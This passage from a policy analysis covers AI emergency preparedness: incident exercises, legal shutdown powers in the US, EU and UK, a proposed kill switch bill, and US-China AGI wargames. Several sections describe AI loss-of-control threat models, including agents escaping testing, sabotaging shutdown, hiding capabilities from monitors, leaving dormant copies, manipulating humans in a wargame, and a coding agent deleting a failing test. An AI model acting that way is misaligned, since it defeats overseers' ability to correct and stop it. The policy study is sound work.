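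Governments have done more to require incident reports than to require rehearsals. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for AI developers have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. That may be enough time for a useful report, but RAND's players had to advise the president on a first response long before investigators could have finished one. The US agencies do ask for drills, but these are voluntary.

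### Who should write the scenario?

The main argument for joint exercises is that officials and companies each hold information the other needs. A developer may know how to stop an agent but not which hospitals depend on it, and the health department may have the opposite problem. Respondents to a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology ran from April to July 2026 saw the most significant defensive gaps in speed of response, legal frameworks and coordination rather than in technology. An exercise with only one side present is a poor test of how the two would coordinate.

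The worry is that companies will influence what everyone learns. Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence, which took part in CISA's first exercise, all sold security for AI systems, so they had an interest in concluding that AI systems need more of it. The US Army's exercise in April 2026 had the same problem because it asked executives to identify useful AI tools. The executives know these tools best, but many also sell them.

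There is little evidence that companies distorted CISA's exercises. Microsoft and Scale AI hosted them, but CISA's own partnership with industry led the first one. The playbook's emphasis on voluntary sharing suits companies, but it also matches the aims CISA had set for the exercises. CISA depends on voluntary cooperation in much of its work. To judge how much influence the companies had, outsiders would need to see what participants objected to in the draft and which objections CISA accepted.

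Officials may not be able to challenge what a company tells them. If a developer says during a tabletop exercise that it needs a day to take its model offline, the discussion will proceed on that basis. Government observers could check the figure by attending a live drill at the company. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary by Kathy Hsu, proposes that agencies and infrastructure operators agree on criteria for their exercises. For an AI developer, these might include how long it takes to reach someone who can stop a model, and whether investigators get the logs before anyone deletes them.

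Organisers can also limit the companies' influence over the scenario. A government institute that tests AI models could write it and ask companies only to correct technical mistakes. It could then run the same scenario with officials alone. If the officials asked for compulsory reporting when alone but voluntary sharing with companies present, the organisers would need to find out whether the companies had taught them something or made them more reluctant to ask for compulsory reporting.

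## Who may order a dangerous AI system shut down?

When players conclude that nobody has the authority to shut a system down, they may have found one of three problems. There may be no law that grants the power. A law may grant it to an official whom nobody in the room can name. Or the right official may order the shutdown but have nobody who can carry it out, and fixing that takes engineers and often the help of other countries.

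The US government showed in June 2026 that it has some power to order AI systems shut down, when it took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline in a single evening.

### An export rule as an off switch

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and gave no specific details of its security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply and that the models were offline for 18 days.

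Commerce could move this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, in which it tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department doesn't have to consult anyone or hold a hearing first. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible.

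The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as releasing the technology, since the export rules treat cloud computing as a service they don't cover. Commerce also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied its order to foreigners from every country.

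Even if the order was lawful, an export rule is poorly suited to an emergency. It depends on who is using a model, but the important question in an emergency is usually what the model is doing. A company that had checked its customers' passports could have obeyed the letter of the order and kept serving Americans. Rozenshtein also points out that controls on a model's parameters could bar some foreign researchers needed to fix the problem.

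### Other powers in Washington

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The government can use it to have its orders filled first, allocate materials and services, and demand information. The Biden administration invoked it to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, in an executive order that has since been rescinded. LawAI, a legal think tank, notes that Congress wrote the act's main powers for steel mills and tank factories, so they are poorly suited to disputes about AI safeguards. They work better for making a company produce something than for making it stop. In an AI emergency, the act might be most useful for reserving computing power for defenders. The extension LawAI describes ran only through September 2026, so an order now would depend on a later renewal.

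Sanctions law covers more than exports, including property in which a foreigner has an interest. But it bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is an even weaker basis for the June order than export controls.

No federal law was written specifically to allow disconnecting a data centre from the network because of what an AI is doing there. The Communications Act lets the president close wire communications facilities, but only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can issue orders, lasting up to 15 days at a time, to protect the power grid. Lawyers could argue that either power covers a data centre, but they would be making an untested argument during a crisis.

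A judge can approve a search warrant by telephone, and the FBI has used warrants to delete malicious software from private companies' servers. A warrant is probably the most practical way to seize a few rented machines. But it requires probable cause linked to a crime, and if AI agents acted without human direction, prosecutors would have to explain who committed the crime.

An emergency does not by itself give the US president the power to order an AI system shut down. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

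### Brussels and London

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose AI model, test the model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

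The procedure is designed for product safety. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. The act also works best for models already on the market, because there is little to withdraw if a model escapes during testing.

National authorities have more direct power over the machines. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, they can give cloud and data centre companies binding instructions to stop or remedy an incident. However, jurisdiction generally belongs to the country where the company has its main EU establishment. If rogue agents were running in a data centre near Frankfurt, the power to intervene might belong to Irish authorities rather than German ones because the company's main EU establishment was in Dublin.

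Britain has no general AI law. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and can't order anyone to withdraw one. But under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations once an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to health services, communications, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. It can use these regulations to confiscate or destroy property, ban specified activities and give officials new functions. The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can do so alone if waiting would cause serious delay.

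The act lets ministers make regulations if existing powers are too slow or might not work, or if finding out whether they have the power would take too long. A British cabinet could therefore act even if its lawyers couldn't agree on who held the authority.

The regulations must be proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. They can't create an offence that carries more than three months in prison, which might not deter a large company. They also have no force over a server in Virginia, for example, even though a British hospital's AI system may well be running on one there.

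| Task | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compel information from a developer | Defense Production Act, if renewed; California's incident reports | The Commission, under the AI Act | Emergency regulations |
| Order a model withdrawn | Commerce, by export-control letter; about 90 minutes in June 2026 | The Commission; usually at least ten working days' notice, less if urgent | Emergency regulations, potentially within hours |
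| Disconnect a data centre | A judge's warrant for particular servers; untested powers over communications and the grid | National cyber authorities, under NIS2 | Emergency regulations |
| Take over coordination | The White House | National governments, with EU bodies helping them coordinate | Ministers, who must appoint coordinators when they make emergency regulations |

### What a developer has to report

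Officials need to know about an incident before they can order a shutdown. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation from the largest developers.

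The definition of a reportable incident in California's SB 53 leaves out some near-disasters. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this significantly increases the risk of catastrophe. If AI agents escaped but hadn't yet hurt anyone, lawyers might reasonably disagree about whether the company had to report it. SB 53 also doesn't give the state power to shut down a model.

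Most frontier AI rules focus on disclosure by developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. A published framework may show what a company plans to do in an emergency, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company the right to step in.

Federal law could also weaken the state's reporting duty. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. If Congress passed a similar law without an equivalent federal reporting duty, the federal government might gain authority over AI emergencies but lose one of its earliest sources of warning.

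### A weekend in Washington

Suppose AI agents start switching off pumps at American water companies at 1 a.m. on a Saturday. The agents run on a model that a Californian developer hosts and that many hospitals also use. The following timeline is invented, except for the 90 minutes between the letter and the withdrawal, which come from the June case.

| Time | What happens | What stands in the way |
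|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 1 a.m. | Engineers want to switch off the model; managers worry about the hospitals | Nothing in law: the company can stop its own model |
| 3 a.m. | An engineer calls CISA, which warns the water companies | CISA can't order the developer to stop |
| 7 a.m. | Homeland Security, Commerce, the FBI and intelligence officials hold a call | They don't know which of them decides |
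| 10 a.m. | Commerce sends an export-control letter | The company's foreign engineers must stop working with the model |
| 11:30 a.m. | The company withdraws the model from all customers | American staff may still run it internally |
| 3 p.m. | The FBI traces copies to rented servers in Virginia and asks a judge for a warrant | The agents may move before it arrives |
| Sunday, 9 a.m. | More copies turn up in Finland | No American order applies there |

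Nobody would have needed to order the hosted model shut down if the managers had agreed with their engineers at 1 a.m. The power to order a shutdown matters when a company and the government disagree about the danger, as they did in June. According to the government's account, as Rozenshtein summarises it, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and the company refused.

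The confusion at 7 a.m. is harder to predict. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary also as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). That gives officials somebody to call, but leading a task force isn't the same as holding the legal power to issue an order, which in this example belongs to the commerce secretary. The White House could largely fix this with a single page listing each power, who holds it, and which deputy can sign at the weekend. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues recommended that the government clarify which agency is responsible for what, because an AI emergency could involve several departments.

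By Sunday, American law is no longer the main issue. Finnish officials might be able to instruct the data centre under NIS2, but someone has to convince them to, and the agents can keep moving in the meantime.

### When nobody can carry out the order

An open-weight model poses this problem from the start. The Commission can make the model's developer stop offering it, and an American export rule might stop some future transfers, but neither removes the copies people have already downloaded. Officials would have to look for the machines running them, which is feasible if an attack needs a large data centre but nearly hopeless if it needs only a few rented servers that look like everyone else's.

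In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also found that early warning depends heavily on developers' own tests and monitoring, although a model may behave differently in a test. They recommend a shared definition, mandatory reporting, protected channels for whistleblowers and better tracking of computing power. Tracking would help most with runaway copies, because officials could narrow down where a large model might be running.

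Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, begins with what an AI system needs to keep running: data centres, networks, electricity and, on a larger scale, robots and factories. He separates accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases in which an AI deliberately works against human control. For accidents, he proposes circuit breakers that trip automatically, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too quickly. Regulators and companies would agree on the trigger beforehand, so nobody would need to find the right official during an emergency, although a badly set breaker could cut off a hospital unnecessarily.

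If an AI resists, officials would need to escalate step by step. They might begin by isolating particular systems, then divide or shut down networks and deny the AI computing power. In the worst case, they would cut off electricity. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that this would cause catastrophic harm, and a loss of power could affect people on life support. He accepts it only to prevent an even worse outcome. Containment isn't enough, because the AI may have left dormant copies that restart once the power returns.

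He therefore wants governments to invest in backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity. Leaders who know that people can get through a shutdown are more likely to order one. A law can't substitute for these supplies, because a president who has the power to turn off the grid but expects thousands of deaths may reasonably hesitate until it is too late.

Gruetzemacher's framework also refers to a detailed playbook from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and to two studies from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. One is about gaps in how the UK government handles loss-of-control risks. The other is about whether an AI has goals its makers didn't intend, whether people can correct it, and how much power it has. These factors could help determine how severe a response should be, since an AI with bad goals but little power might need only a local shutdown.

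These plans are proposals that mostly describe what governments and developers should be able to do. Someone still has to give a particular official the power to take each step.

### The kill switch bill

In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to create a power to order dangerous AI systems shut down. Lieu argues that in June the US government had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

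Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, could order a company to limit or shut down an AI system. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that one of these had happened outside structured testing:

- the AI, or someone else, sabotaged or interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction
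- the AI did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
- the AI hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- the AI pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The company would have to save the model's parameters and logs, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

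In the weekend example, this would help most at 7 a.m., because officials would know who decides and could act on what the model was doing. Instead of a shutdown, they could also choose one of the milder steps the bill suggests, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These might have kept the hospitals running.

The bill would do less about the copies. It covers companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would probably not cover a cloud company that unknowingly rented servers to rogue agents. Nor would it cover a developer that only publishes its model's parameters, unless CISA used its power under the bill to widen the definition.

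The order would also have to go to a particular company, so officials would need to know whose AI was responsible. The attack in Robot Insurgency killed well over the bill's threshold of ten people, but in the first turn the players wouldn't have known which company to send the order to. The bill's exception for testing could also cause disputes. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that an OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment the week before. An escaped model is no longer in the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. A company's lawyers could still argue that the incident was part of structured testing, though Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

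Companies that ignored an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. For a company earning $500 million a year from its model, that is about 15 times the model's daily revenue. But a company earning more than about $7.3 billion a year from its model would lose more by switching it off than by paying the fine. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and with the largest companies it might have to.

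The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident, which is slow for an emergency law because the agents could be anywhere by then. Its more useful provision would require companies to maintain a working way to stop their models before an incident occurs. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's supporters say that no law currently guarantees this.

### Commerce or Homeland Security?

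The bill isn't law. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that he wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers before its new members arrived in January. Senator John Kennedy planned a separate kill switch bill in September, but senators didn't expect it to advance, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

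By early December, Congress also had three broader proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain:

| Proposal | Main approach | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |
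| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

The SAFE draft matters most for emergencies because it would let the commerce secretary order a halt almost as soon as it became law. Most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months, so for more than a year the secretary might have the power to stop a model without evaluators to judge whether that was necessary. Congress could fix this by first sending a few evaluators to the companies with the most capable models. Wasil and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in 2024, with auditors based inside AI companies as resident inspectors are at nuclear plants.

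If Congress passed both this draft and the Lieu-Moran bill unchanged, it would create the missing power to order a company to stop, but would give it to two cabinet secretaries, who might disagree or each wait for the other. It would be better to choose one department and require the other to supply advice and staff. Homeland Security has CISA's contacts with infrastructure operators, and Commerce has the centre that tests AI models, so either would be a reasonable choice.

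### Abuse and mistakes

Critics of the Lieu-Moran bill fear that the government would use it for other purposes. The claim in WCBM's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026) that it would let the government shut down AI "on a whim" is exaggerated, because the secretary has to find that a listed incident has occurred and choose a proportionate response. But one listed incident, an AI system pursuing a goal nobody intended, is very broad. It arguably covers an AI coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The bill doesn't require any harm in such a case, so a secretary looking for a pretext could probably find one at any large developer.

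The June order shows why this worries people who don't object to shutdown powers in general. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* reports speculation that the government had singled the company out, and notes that secret, one-off orders prevent the public from judging the threat. This doesn't prove that the order was political, but the government could not easily show otherwise without published criteria.

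Anthropic, which lost its two best models for 18 days, says the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it uses a transparent and fair legal process. So the company's disagreement was mainly about the safeguards.

The bill provides some of these, including a court review and a report to Congress, neither of which came with the June letter. But the secretary who issues an order also decides the first appeal, and the order has no expiry date. Information that companies submit would be exempt from public records requests, which would protect details of security flaws but make it harder for outsiders to check the decision. The bill also wouldn't repeal the export rules, so a government could avoid the bill's procedure by sending another letter.

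Congress could borrow from Britain by making a shutdown order lapse after seven days unless a court or Congress extended it. The secretary could still act within hours on thin evidence, but would soon have to justify the decision to one of them. A company could also survive a mistaken order more easily. The limit would be risky only if the court were slow, so the law would also have to provide for a judge on call.

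Even a justified order can hurt people who depend on the model. Spencer Fane notes that the June letters gave Anthropic's customers no notice or protection. The Lieu-Moran bill requires CISA to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. It also requires the company to warn users, but a warning doesn't help a hospital that has no other system to switch to.

It is also unclear whether anyone could use these powers well at short notice. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary on California's and Congress's November proposals, objects that they don't define what evidence a shutdown requires and that they rely on procedures that may never have been tested. The Lieu-Moran bill would give CISA 90 days to write the rule requiring companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for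 doing so. Companies might spend the three months in between building switches to different designs. CISA could use that time to send each company a practice order at night and measure how long the company takes to stop a test copy of its model.

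## How do players respond when a rival state is part of the AI crisis?

A government that could prevent a disaster by shutting down a dangerous model may still hesitate if it thinks a rival is close behind, because the shutdown could give the rival the lead. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario were in a similar position and disagreed about how much the lead was worth.

RAND ran the scenario six times. Its sessions usually have ten to 16 players, which would mean 60 to 96 people in total. Players first had to respond to China's 12-month crash programme to reach AGI, then to an American company that said it had already reached AGI and wanted help.

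### What is it worth to be first?

Being first to develop AGI could bring a lasting advantage if AGI speeds up AI research, because the leader might then pull further ahead every month. But if rivals can copy the method or steal the model, they may catch up within half a year. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether a lead would last and what the leader could do with it.

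The more a player thought being first in AI mattered, the more willing they were to consider measures that would help American developers but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who put more weight on safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing that would make people in both countries safer in the long run.

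Players therefore had to judge how long a lead would last and how dangerous the race was. Someone could reasonably believe both that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world and that racing to build it could kill everyone. They would then have strong reasons to race and to negotiate.

Players' responses also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Bypassing them is risky because they give other departments a chance to challenge the president's advisers. Without that challenge, advisers who are wrong about the advantage are less likely to find out in time.

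Players often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies. They also suggested giving AI labs access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Not all of this would help in a 12-month race, because new power stations usually take years to build, although opening a database might take weeks.

The link between players' beliefs and their advice doesn't prove that the beliefs came first. Wanting to confront China might have made some players more likely to believe that a lead would last. RAND could test this by telling some groups that experts expect the lead to last six months and telling others ten years. If both gave the same advice, a better technical assessment would probably do little to settle the argument.

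### How two cautious governments can end up racing

RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* analyses the same choice mathematically. In the model, a country decides whether to speed up by weighing the perceived gain from being first against the perceived risk. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

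A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. If neither country races, each scores zero. If only one races, it gains the value of being first and the other loses the same amount. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning, so on average the gain and loss cancel out. Racing can cause a catastrophe in which each country loses 100 points, and a catastrophe is twice as likely if both race.

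| Value of being first | Risk if one races / both race | Score if the rival holds back | Score if the rival races | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% / 20% | Race: 20; hold back: 0 | Race: −20; hold back: −40 | Race |
| 5 | 10% / 20% | Race: −5; hold back: 0 | Race: −20; hold back: −15 | Hold back |
| 30 | 40% / 80% | Race: −10; hold back: 0 | Race: −80; hold back: −70 | Hold back |

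In the first row, both countries race and score −20, although they could both have scored zero. This can happen even if neither is reckless or hostile. A smaller prize, as in the second row, or a greater danger, as in the third, is enough to make both hold back. This roughly matches the split in Two Moonshots, where players who expected a lasting advantage leaned towards racing and those who stressed the danger leaned towards a deal.

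The example leaves out that the two governments may disagree about the risk, that neither can easily see whether the other is holding back, and that they can do more than race or wait. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China with sabotage as an option. In his basic model, the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

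These models are useful for interpreting exercises because they show the effect of payoffs without human players. If an organiser builds similar payoffs into a game, calm and well-informed players may race simply because they understand the rules.

### A runaway model and a foreign hand

The Institute for Security and Technology ran a simulation that combined a safety crisis with a rivalry between states. It took place in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium on emerging technologies. Participants played parts of the US government, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China.

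The crisis began with a suspected loss of control at an AI lab and grew to include foreign interference, weak infrastructure and a possible Chinese AGI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the teams struggled with how to verify the intelligence and contain the threat, and with what response would be proportionate, legal and ethical.

Each new piece of information makes the earlier ones harder to act on. If the model has escaped, the government should warn other countries, including China, so they can protect their networks. But if a foreign intelligence service tampered with the model, a warning may reveal to that service how much investigators know. And if China has AGI, halting work at the American lab looks riskier, even though the danger may have started there. Players in Robot Insurgency faced a similar dilemma when they didn't know whether China was the attacker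 or a partner they needed.

One attendee, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. That is slightly too strong. Three months earlier, CISA had published its playbook for sharing information about AI incidents, though it wouldn't have helped anyone decide what to say to Beijing. Huang also doubted that any single plan could cover all the possible threats.

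The institute's account doesn't say how many people played or what the teams decided, so readers can't tell from it whether the rivalry made the teams more aggressive. The institute concluded that current ways of responding to crises may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. The exercise is weak evidence for this because it was a single session and the organisers chose how fast and ambiguous the threat would be.

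### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

China can't respond to the players in Two Moonshots, but it can in Intelligence Rising, where a team plays it. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which introduced an early version of Intelligence Rising, presents role play as a way to explore plausible futures, find critical decisions, educate people and raise awareness.

The exercise usually has four teams, some representing governments such as the United States and China and others representing AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu. Each team decides what to do as AI improves, and facilitators adjudicate the results. This makes it a wargame, though its designers also call it a tabletop exercise.

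*Beyond human control* (2025) describes a game played in Paris by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. After about an hour, the game had reached 2026 and the American team had decided to block all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that the ban had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

The moderator's ruling is plausible. A China that can no longer buy Taiwanese chips has less to lose if a war destroys Taiwan's chip factories. But an invasion would still do China enormous harm, and China might put its money into its own factories instead. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 without setting off a war, although a complete ban would go further. A different moderator might have left the odds of invasion unchanged, leading the American team to conclude that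 a chip ban was safe.

The main evidence comes from the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed. They found that tech firms generally end up racing each other, and that firms stress safety when they talk to governments but often give it low priority internally. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that simulated governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

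Besides racing, players repeatedly reached international agreements, though these often came under strain. Good cybersecurity was crucial because a team could lose its lead if a rival stole its work. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game. Problems such as misinformation and bias appeared long before AI became very powerful. The games ended in very different ways.

Forty-three games is a large number for this field, but the analysis draws on the experience of the facilitators, who also decided the results of the players' moves. A facilitator who believes that races are dangerous may introduce more dangerous events in a race, and may remember those games best. Independent observers could check for this bias by coding recordings of the games.

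The words "generally" and "sometimes" also cover a wide range of frequencies. Planners might treat an attack on the leader as a remote possibility if governments attacked in three games out of 43, but it would be one of the first things to prepare for if they attacked in 20.

### Playing the AI in AI 2027

In another wargame, from the AI Futures Project, one player acts as the AI. The project is a non-profit whose AI 2027 scenario describes how AI could take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities while the United States and China compete. According to its *About Us* page, people can run the exercise themselves or have the project run it for them.

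In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which his character became more capable, including at training stronger AI systems. He began by rolling dice that helped decide whether the AI's goals matched what people want, so the other players couldn't be sure whether it was loyal.

As Adler points out, he isn't a superintelligence, and a real one would probably come up with better plans. A human playing the AI may therefore make it too easy to beat. An umpire can also make it too hard to beat by letting it persuade or outwit anyone.

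A participant in two versions of the exercise has published notes showing how the outcome differed when players were briefed differently. In one version, the US executive branch was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. The AIs easily won the other version, in which China had those qualities and was determined to prevent both human extinction and American dominance of AI, while the remaining players acted roughly as the organisers expected their real counterparts to act.

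The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks failed, it could carry on and probably win the race, so China had good reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. When China was the worried side, it had little to offer a United States that didn't take the danger seriously. It couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose Washington.

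Another person involved thought that China could have pushed harder for an early deal. The scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to negotiate. Starting three years earlier might have given China more options, such as building up its own computing power before proposing a treaty.

The second game also showed how a conflict between states could help an AI. The AIs used disagreements between people to advance their own goals, often by advising the people in dispute. American labs missed the problem because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. The participant wasn't sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the game.

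At one point in the exercise, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more important, because new chips now made up a larger share of what was left. For example, if Taiwan's monthly output had equalled 3% of the world's computing power, it would have equalled 15% after four-fifths of that power was destroyed. A government considering a strike on a rival's data centres should therefore expect the fight over chip factories to get worse.

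Two games with one published observer are too little evidence to show that the briefing caused the different outcomes, since the players and the dice also differed. But the comparison suggests that which government is cautious may matter a great deal, and organisers rarely vary this. If so, an exercise in which only Americans propose a pause could make an agreement look easier than it would be if another government proposed it.

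### Does the race come from the players or the rules?

Players in Intelligence Rising race partly because its designers built the game around conditions that resemble a race to advanced AI, and one of the game's purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Their competition therefore doesn't show that countries will race. How they behave during the race, such as whether they neglect safety or break an agreement, is more useful evidence.

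The rules of a game only partly determine how players respond. Players in Intelligence Rising reached agreements even though the game was about a race, and players in Two Moonshots disagreed with each other after hearing the same briefing. Players' own views of China and of AI clearly affected what they recommended.

The briefing can still favour one view. Two Moonshots opens with a huge Chinese programme and a 12-month deadline, so players start by thinking about how to keep up. If the first turn had reported a serious accident at a Chinese lab, they would probably have talked more about safety. RAND had good reasons to use a race, since the president might face one, but the sessions can't show how often officials would choose to race in other circumstances.

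A fixed ending can also make players more competitive, because a team that breaks an agreement near the end won't have to deal with the other teams for long. Real governments have to deal with each other for decades, and one that breaks an agreement may find that nobody trusts it. Organisers could reduce this effect by not telling players which turn will be the last.

The players may not be typical either. People who volunteer for a game about superintelligence probably take the technology more seriously than the average official does. That could make them more cautious about it, or more convinced that building it first would be decisive.

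Organisers could separate these influences by changing one thing at a time. Suppose 80% of groups race when told that the advantage will last, and 40% when told that it will be short-lived. Researchers would have a good chance of detecting that difference with about 23 groups per briefing, or 46 games in total. That is slightly more than Intelligence Rising's 43 in four years, but RAND's sessions are much shorter, and the 52 that Girven counted took only about a year. RAND could probably run such a comparison if it concentrated on a single scenario.

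Facilitators can also tilt a game without meaning to. If two of them judged the same list of moves separately, readers could see how often they disagreed. One participant in the AI Futures Project's exercise, which can last six hours or more, complained that the game master had too little time to judge players' more creative strategies properly. If facilitators wrote rulings beforehand for the most common moves, such as a chip ban or a cyberattack on a lab, they would have more time to judge the rest.

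The question an exercise is designed to answer also affects what its organisers learn. CNAS (2026) recommends an exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to block a Chinese AGI. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress towards AGI. An exercise on intervention alone would produce a list of ways to intervene. The organisers would learn more if players could also negotiate or do nothing, and if another group decided how China would respond.

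### Who plays China?

The people who play China in these exercises are often not Chinese. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a Taiwan crisis exercise in Washington in which congressional staffers and China specialists played China's military leaders. The players in Two Moonshots were all on the American side. In CSIS's Taiwan exercise, an AI agent played Beijing.

A specialist who has studied Chinese policy for 20 years may play China well. But American specialists read many of the same documents and talk to each other, so they can share a mistake that nobody in the room would notice. For instance, because people in Washington see AGI as the decisive prize, specialists may assume that Beijing does too. If Chinese leaders cared more about using AI in factories and public services, an American threat to win the race to AGI would give Washington less leverage than players expected.

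The public accounts of these exercises don't describe a session with Chinese officials, so they give no good basis for saying how those officials' choices would differ. This gap is serious because many of the proposals depend on China's cooperation. American players have wanted an entente and a back channel to Beijing, but an American playing a Chinese minister can't show that a real one would respond.

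Inviting Chinese officials to Washington would only partly solve this. They would probably stay close to official positions in front of Americans, who might hold back as well. Running the same scenario separately in both countries would be more promising, with each group playing its own government and predicting the other's decision. The organisers could then exchange only the decisions and predictions. If the American group expected China to reject a pause but the Chinese group had proposed one, both governments would learn about the misunderstanding without revealing how they had reached their decisions.

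## Can AI models take the place of human players?

Organisers who can't get a Chinese official to play China can ask an American specialist or try an AI model. They can do the same for anyone else who is hard to recruit. ARI, an American policy group, sketches a Pentagon wargame in which four-star generals and undersecretaries are invited but send substitutes. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* puts the cost of a typical analytical wargame for the US government at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. A model is cheaper and always available.

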